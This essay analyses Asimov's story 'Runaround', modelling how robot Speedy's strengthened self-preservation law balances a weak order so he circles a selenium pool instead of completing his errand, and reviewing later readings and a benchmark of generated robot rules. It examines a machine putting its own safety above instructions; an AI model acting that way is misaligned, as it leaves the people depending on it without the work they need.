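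To apply the laws as written, a machine also has to understand English. Roboticists gave this in 2009 as the reason they couldn't build the laws into robots, according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can now put rules in plain English into an AI language model's instructions. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) generated both rules and dilemmas from a language model's recall of 824 works, mostly science fiction, and tested whether the rules improved a model's decisions. People voted on which decisions were acceptable, producing 264 labeled answers to 51 questions. The model's decisions matched the human votes 79.4% of the time without any rules and 95.8% with the generated rules. Under adversarial prompts, written to push the model toward bad decisions, the rules raised agreement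 from 23.3% to 92.3%.

### Asimov's reply

Asimov found the gaps useful. In a remark that Clarke quotes, he wrote that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts his stories needed, and that to his relief he could always find a new angle. Clarke took the inconsistencies as a sign that the laws were mainly a literary device.

In 1981 he also argued, more seriously, that the laws apply to every tool people use. A tool must be safe to handle, must do its job unless that would endanger the user, and should stay intact unless its use or someone's safety requires its destruction. The ranking fits real devices quite well. A safety switch that cuts the power when current leaks protects the user but stops the work, and a fuse destroys itself to prevent a fire.

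The comparison with tools fits the inaction clause less well. A hammer should be safe to use, but nobody expects it to rescue people from other dangers. A robot also has to judge what is dangerous as it acts, whereas a tool's designer makes that judgment in advance. A decent person is a closer model for the duty to rescue, and Asimov made that comparison too. In "Evidence", an opponent suspects a politician of being a robot but can't prove it from the politician's behavior, because a robot that follows the Three Laws acts much like a good man.

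## How two laws trap the robot in "Runaround"

When "Runaround" opens, Powell and Donovan have been on Mercury for twelve hours and are already likely to die there. Their job is to report on reopening a mining station that has stood empty for ten years. The photo-cell banks that protect the station from the sun are failing. To repair them, the men need a kilogram of selenium, which lies in open pools on the planet's sunlit side. They can't fetch it themselves because their heat-resistant suits last only twenty minutes in direct sunlight. Donovan has sent the one modern robot they brought, SPD 13 or "Speedy", to the nearest pool, seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy still hasn't come back.

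These details come from the book text. Rubin's account of the magazine text gives the same outline, from the failing photo-cells to the rescue, but Asimov may have changed individual lines, as he did with the laws.

### Why Speedy circles the pool

Donovan follows Speedy's radio signal for two hours and plots his positions on a map. The dots form a rough circle around the pool, which Speedy has gone around four times. The two men ride after him on a pair of huge robots left by an earlier expedition, using a mine tunnel that comes out about three miles from the pool. When they find Speedy, he is staggering. He invites them to play catch, recites scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan's comic operas, and runs off again.

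Powell works out the cause by first identifying the danger. The crystals on the ground suggest volcanic activity, so gas, including carbon monoxide, is probably seeping out near the pool. Carbon monoxide combines with iron to form iron carbonyl, which evaporates easily. Speedy is mostly iron, so the gas can corrode him.

Speedy is "as expensive as a battleship", so his makers strengthened the Third Law in his model and mentioned this in their advance notices. Powell then asks Donovan for the exact words of the order. Donovan remembers saying that they needed some selenium, telling Speedy where to find it, and adding "Go get it." He didn't make the order urgent because he thought the errand was routine.

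Powell explains Speedy's behavior through what Asimov calls potentials, or how strongly each law acts on a robot at a given moment. When a robot is ordered into danger, the Second Law normally has a higher potential than the Third, and the robot obeys. In Speedy's case, the Third Law's potential is unusually high and the Second Law's unusually low. The Third Law's potential rises with the danger as he nears the pool, so at a certain distance the two are equal. Speedy is stuck on the circle of points at that distance.

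Powell, who admits he is no robot specialist, guesses that Speedy sings because at equilibrium half the paths in his brain are "out of kilter", including those that a drunk human loses control of. The guess matters to the plot because a robot in this state won't take new orders. Otherwise Donovan could repeat the first order more firmly.

### A model of the balance

Asimov gave no formula for the potentials, but an invented one shows how the trap works. Suppose the Third Law pushes the robot away from the pool with strength S/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is the robot's distance from the pool in miles and S is the push at the pool itself. This push weakens with distance, while the order pulls the robot toward the pool with a constant strength R. The robot moves toward the pool wherever the pull is stronger than the push.

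With S = 4 and R = 5, the push never rises above 4, so the robot walks all the way to the pool. This is Powell's example of an ordinary robot following an order into danger.

Speedy's Third Law is stronger and his order is weaker, say S = 10 and R = 2. The two strengths are equal when 10/(1 + *d*²) = 2, which gives *d* = 2, so he stops two miles short.

| Distance from the pool (miles) | Push with S = 10 | Push with S = 20 |
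|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

This balance is stable, so small disturbances can't free Speedy. If he strays out to three miles, the push falls to 1 and the order pulls him back in. If he moves in to one mile, the push rises to 5 and drives him back out.

A more emphatic order would have prevented the trap. With R = 12, the pull exceeds the push even at the pool, where the push is 10, so Speedy fetches the selenium. Whenever S is larger than R, the robot stops at *d* = √(S/R − 1).

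The model explains the circle but not why Speedy runs around it. If the two laws push him equally in opposite directions, he should stop at the first point he reaches on the circle. Powell says only that Speedy follows the circle, and the best available explanation is that he's "drunk".

### Why the oxalic acid fails

The men consider riding to the pool themselves, but it is at least two miles from the cliff and the old robots walk at four miles an hour, so the trip would take half an hour in suits that last twenty minutes. They can't catch Speedy either, since he runs fifteen times as fast as their mounts. Meanwhile, the carbon monoxide is corroding him.

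Donovan suggests that if they can't give a stronger order, they can raise the other potential by increasing the danger, and so drive Speedy away from the pool. The station's laboratory has oxalic acid, which breaks down when heated into carbon dioxide, water and carbon monoxide. The men spend hours fetching it, and by the time they return Speedy is limping. Their robots throw two jars, which smash on the hot ground behind him. He backs away from the gas and then runs toward the men. Powell announces that Speedy will take orders now, and the men ride for the shade. When Donovan looks back, Speedy is drifting toward his old circle.

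The table shows that doubling S from 10 to 20 only moves the balance from two miles to three, where Speedy is just as stuck as before. When the gas disperses, S falls back to 10. The push at three miles is now only 1 against a pull of 2, so he returns to the two-mile circle. To hold him at the station, seventeen miles away, the men would need to raise S to 580 and keep it there. Powell reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic when he says that seven tons of acid wouldn't have been enough.

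The plan might have had a better chance if either man had given Speedy an order as he ran toward them. They turned for the cliff instead, because Powell was getting hot. But Speedy was still babbling, so he might not have listened.

### The rescue

"We've got to get outside both rules," Powell says, which leaves the First Law. Its inaction clause means a man in mortal danger should break the balance. Donovan wants to draw lots for the job. Powell proposes that whoever first works out the cube of fourteen should go, then immediately gives the answer, which he had calculated beforehand.

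Powell rides out on the old robot, dismounts about three hundred yards from Speedy and walks on until he is too far from the shade to get back, either on foot or on the robot. He calls out that it's a matter of life or death. Speedy takes one step forward, stops, and quotes *Iolanthe*.

The old robot responds first. It dates from a time when manufacturers were trying to convince the public that robots were safe, and its makers built it to move only with a human on its back. Now it walks toward Powell without a rider and apologizes for doing so. Powell wants Speedy and orders the old robot to stop, but it keeps coming because he is in danger. The First Law outranks obedience, so it overrides both Powell's order and the rule about riders, which works much like a standing order. Powell had rejected an earlier plan partly because he thought these robots would never carry an unconscious man back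 to the cliff without orders, and the robot's response proves him wrong.

Powell shouts that he's dying. Speedy, suddenly sober and very confused, seizes him and carries him to the shade. The First Law has pulled Speedy out of the circle and toward Powell, which no change to the potentials of the Second and Third Laws could do.

While Powell is unconscious, Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and Speedy returns in forty-two minutes and three seconds. His success doesn't prove that a firmer order would have been enough the first time, because the second pool may have no gas around it.

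### Ranked laws and adjustable strengths

Under the strict ranking that Powell recites, Speedy should obey his order and walk into the gas to get the selenium, even if he corrodes in the attempt. The robot's price and the tone of the order are not factors in the laws as worded.

Speedy gets stuck because his makers gave the laws adjustable strengths. Powell moves from the ranking to the potentials within a few lines and doesn't seem to notice that they are different designs. The two designs usually give the same result because the makers normally set the potential of an order above that of danger, which in the model means keeping R larger than S. Speedy's makers raised the potential of danger, Donovan set the potential of his order too low, and nothing in the design kept the order's potential higher.

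Once S is larger than R, Speedy's distance from the pool determines which law takes priority. The Second Law outranks the Third, as it should, until he comes within two miles, where the Third takes priority. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes much of *I, Robot* as an exploration of what goes wrong when someone changes the strength of the rules or reorders them. In "Runaround" the makers change only the strength, which is enough to reverse the order near the pool.

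A common view of the story, that Speedy follows the laws as intended, is only partly right. Rubin takes roughly this view of the robot stories from "Runaround" onward, in which the laws often seem to be broken "but are really working as designed". Speedy's brain has no fault, his makers strengthened the Third Law deliberately, and he responds correctly to both potentials. But he doesn't do what the Third Law says, since he puts his own safety ahead of an order. His makers can't have wanted this result either, because they strengthened the law to protect an expensive machine, and he spends hours in corrosive gas without bringing back any selenium.

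The potentials keep Speedy from going back to report the danger, as a robot acting in its owner's interest would. As soon as he retreats far enough to be safe, the order pulls him in again. Letting the Third Law sometimes win can still be reasonably defended, since no sensible owner would sacrifice a robot as expensive as a battleship to a routine errand. Donovan himself would probably have told Speedy to come home if he had known about the gas.

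The laws and the potentials fit together better if Powell's recital only summarizes how robots normally behave and the potentials actually control that behavior. Asimov may have meant this. If so, the exception clauses describe the robot's typical settings but guarantee nothing.

### Why the First Law did not act sooner

Powell and Donovan will die without the selenium, so it is strange that the First Law doesn't make Speedy go straight through the gas at the start. The story only partly explains this. As Donovan remembers it, his order mentioned a need for selenium but no danger to anyone, and Asimov never says what Speedy knows about the photo-cell banks. Powell thinks of using the First Law but at first holds back because the plan is desperate.

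Most likely, he doesn't know that the men's lives depend on them. If so, he would have no reason to connect a routine errand with harm to a human, and only the Second and Third Laws would apply. His first meeting with the men in the sunlight need not have alarmed him either, since they were wearing suits and could still reach the shade.

But Speedy is an advanced robot, and he may have noticed that the station's protection was failing. If so, the harm was still several days away, and perhaps a distant harm sets up only a weak potential. His behavior during the rescue gives this some support, since he takes only one step when Powell says it is "life or death" and comes only when Powell is close to collapse. The First Law would then vary in strength like the other two, although Powell insists that the other two "can't stand against it". The delay could equally come from Speedy's drunken state,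 since the old robot, whose brain is slow but clear, sets off before he does.

Before the rescue, the two men call Speedy, chase him and throw acid near him, but oddly, neither tries telling him over the radio that they'll die without the selenium. That fact should have overridden everything else, though he might have been too confused to take it in.

Some accounts of the story mistakenly describe the conflict as one between human life and the robot's own survival. A Vanderbilt University Libraries exhibition page, for example, says that one of the two laws in conflict requires Speedy "to act to preserve human life". That would be the First Law, but Speedy is trapped between the Second and the Third. The ending depends on this difference. When Powell collapses in the sun, human life and self-preservation do come into conflict, and Speedy saves him. Powell's walk would have been pointless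 if those two had been in balance from the start.

A 2012 blog post on Asimov's story makes a smaller mistake. It quotes the equilibrium passage but says that the makers strengthened the Third Law because Mercury is so hostile. Powell says they did it because the robot was expensive. He also says that Speedy is perfectly adapted to normal conditions on Mercury, which is how he realizes that something about the area around the pool must be abnormal.

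### Later readers

"Runaround" has mattered more for its ideas than for its quality as a story. Rubin, who reviewed the March 1942 issue seventy years later, ranked four of the other six stories in it higher. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, was fourteen when the issue came out. In a *New York Times* article of April 1992, the month Asimov died, John Markoff quoted him as saying that after the story appeared he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". Minsky was looking back fifty years, and in the quoted remark he doesn't say what in the story struck him. Powell's diagnosis is a good candidate, because it explains apparent madness as the result of two simple tendencies of equal strength.

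On September 15, 2026, the investor Tyler Winklevoss wrote that AI companies could "hardcode Asimov's Laws of Robotics into their models today" and asked what they were waiting for. Novak (2026), in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI*, named "Runaround" as the source of the laws and replied that they wouldn't solve every problem. The story supports Novak, since Speedy has all three laws built into his brain and nearly gets two people killed.

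Nine days later, Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) opened with Speedy's circling to introduce the same debate. Kristen French correctly explains that Speedy's makers emphasized the Third Law because he was so expensive. She calls the errand a "critical mission" to save the men, which is true from their point of view, but she omits half the cause of the trouble, which is that Donovan gave the order as if it were routine. She also describes a "logic loop between conflicting orders", but Speedy has only one order, and it conflicts with a built-in law.

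French argues that many of Asimov's stories show how hard it is to apply the laws without disaster, because there is no universal definition of harm and a robot may struggle to weigh harms to different people. That explanation fits "Liar!", where Herbie's trouble begins when he counts hurt feelings as injuries, but not "Runaround", where nobody doubts what harm means and a perfect definition would still have left Speedy circling the pool.
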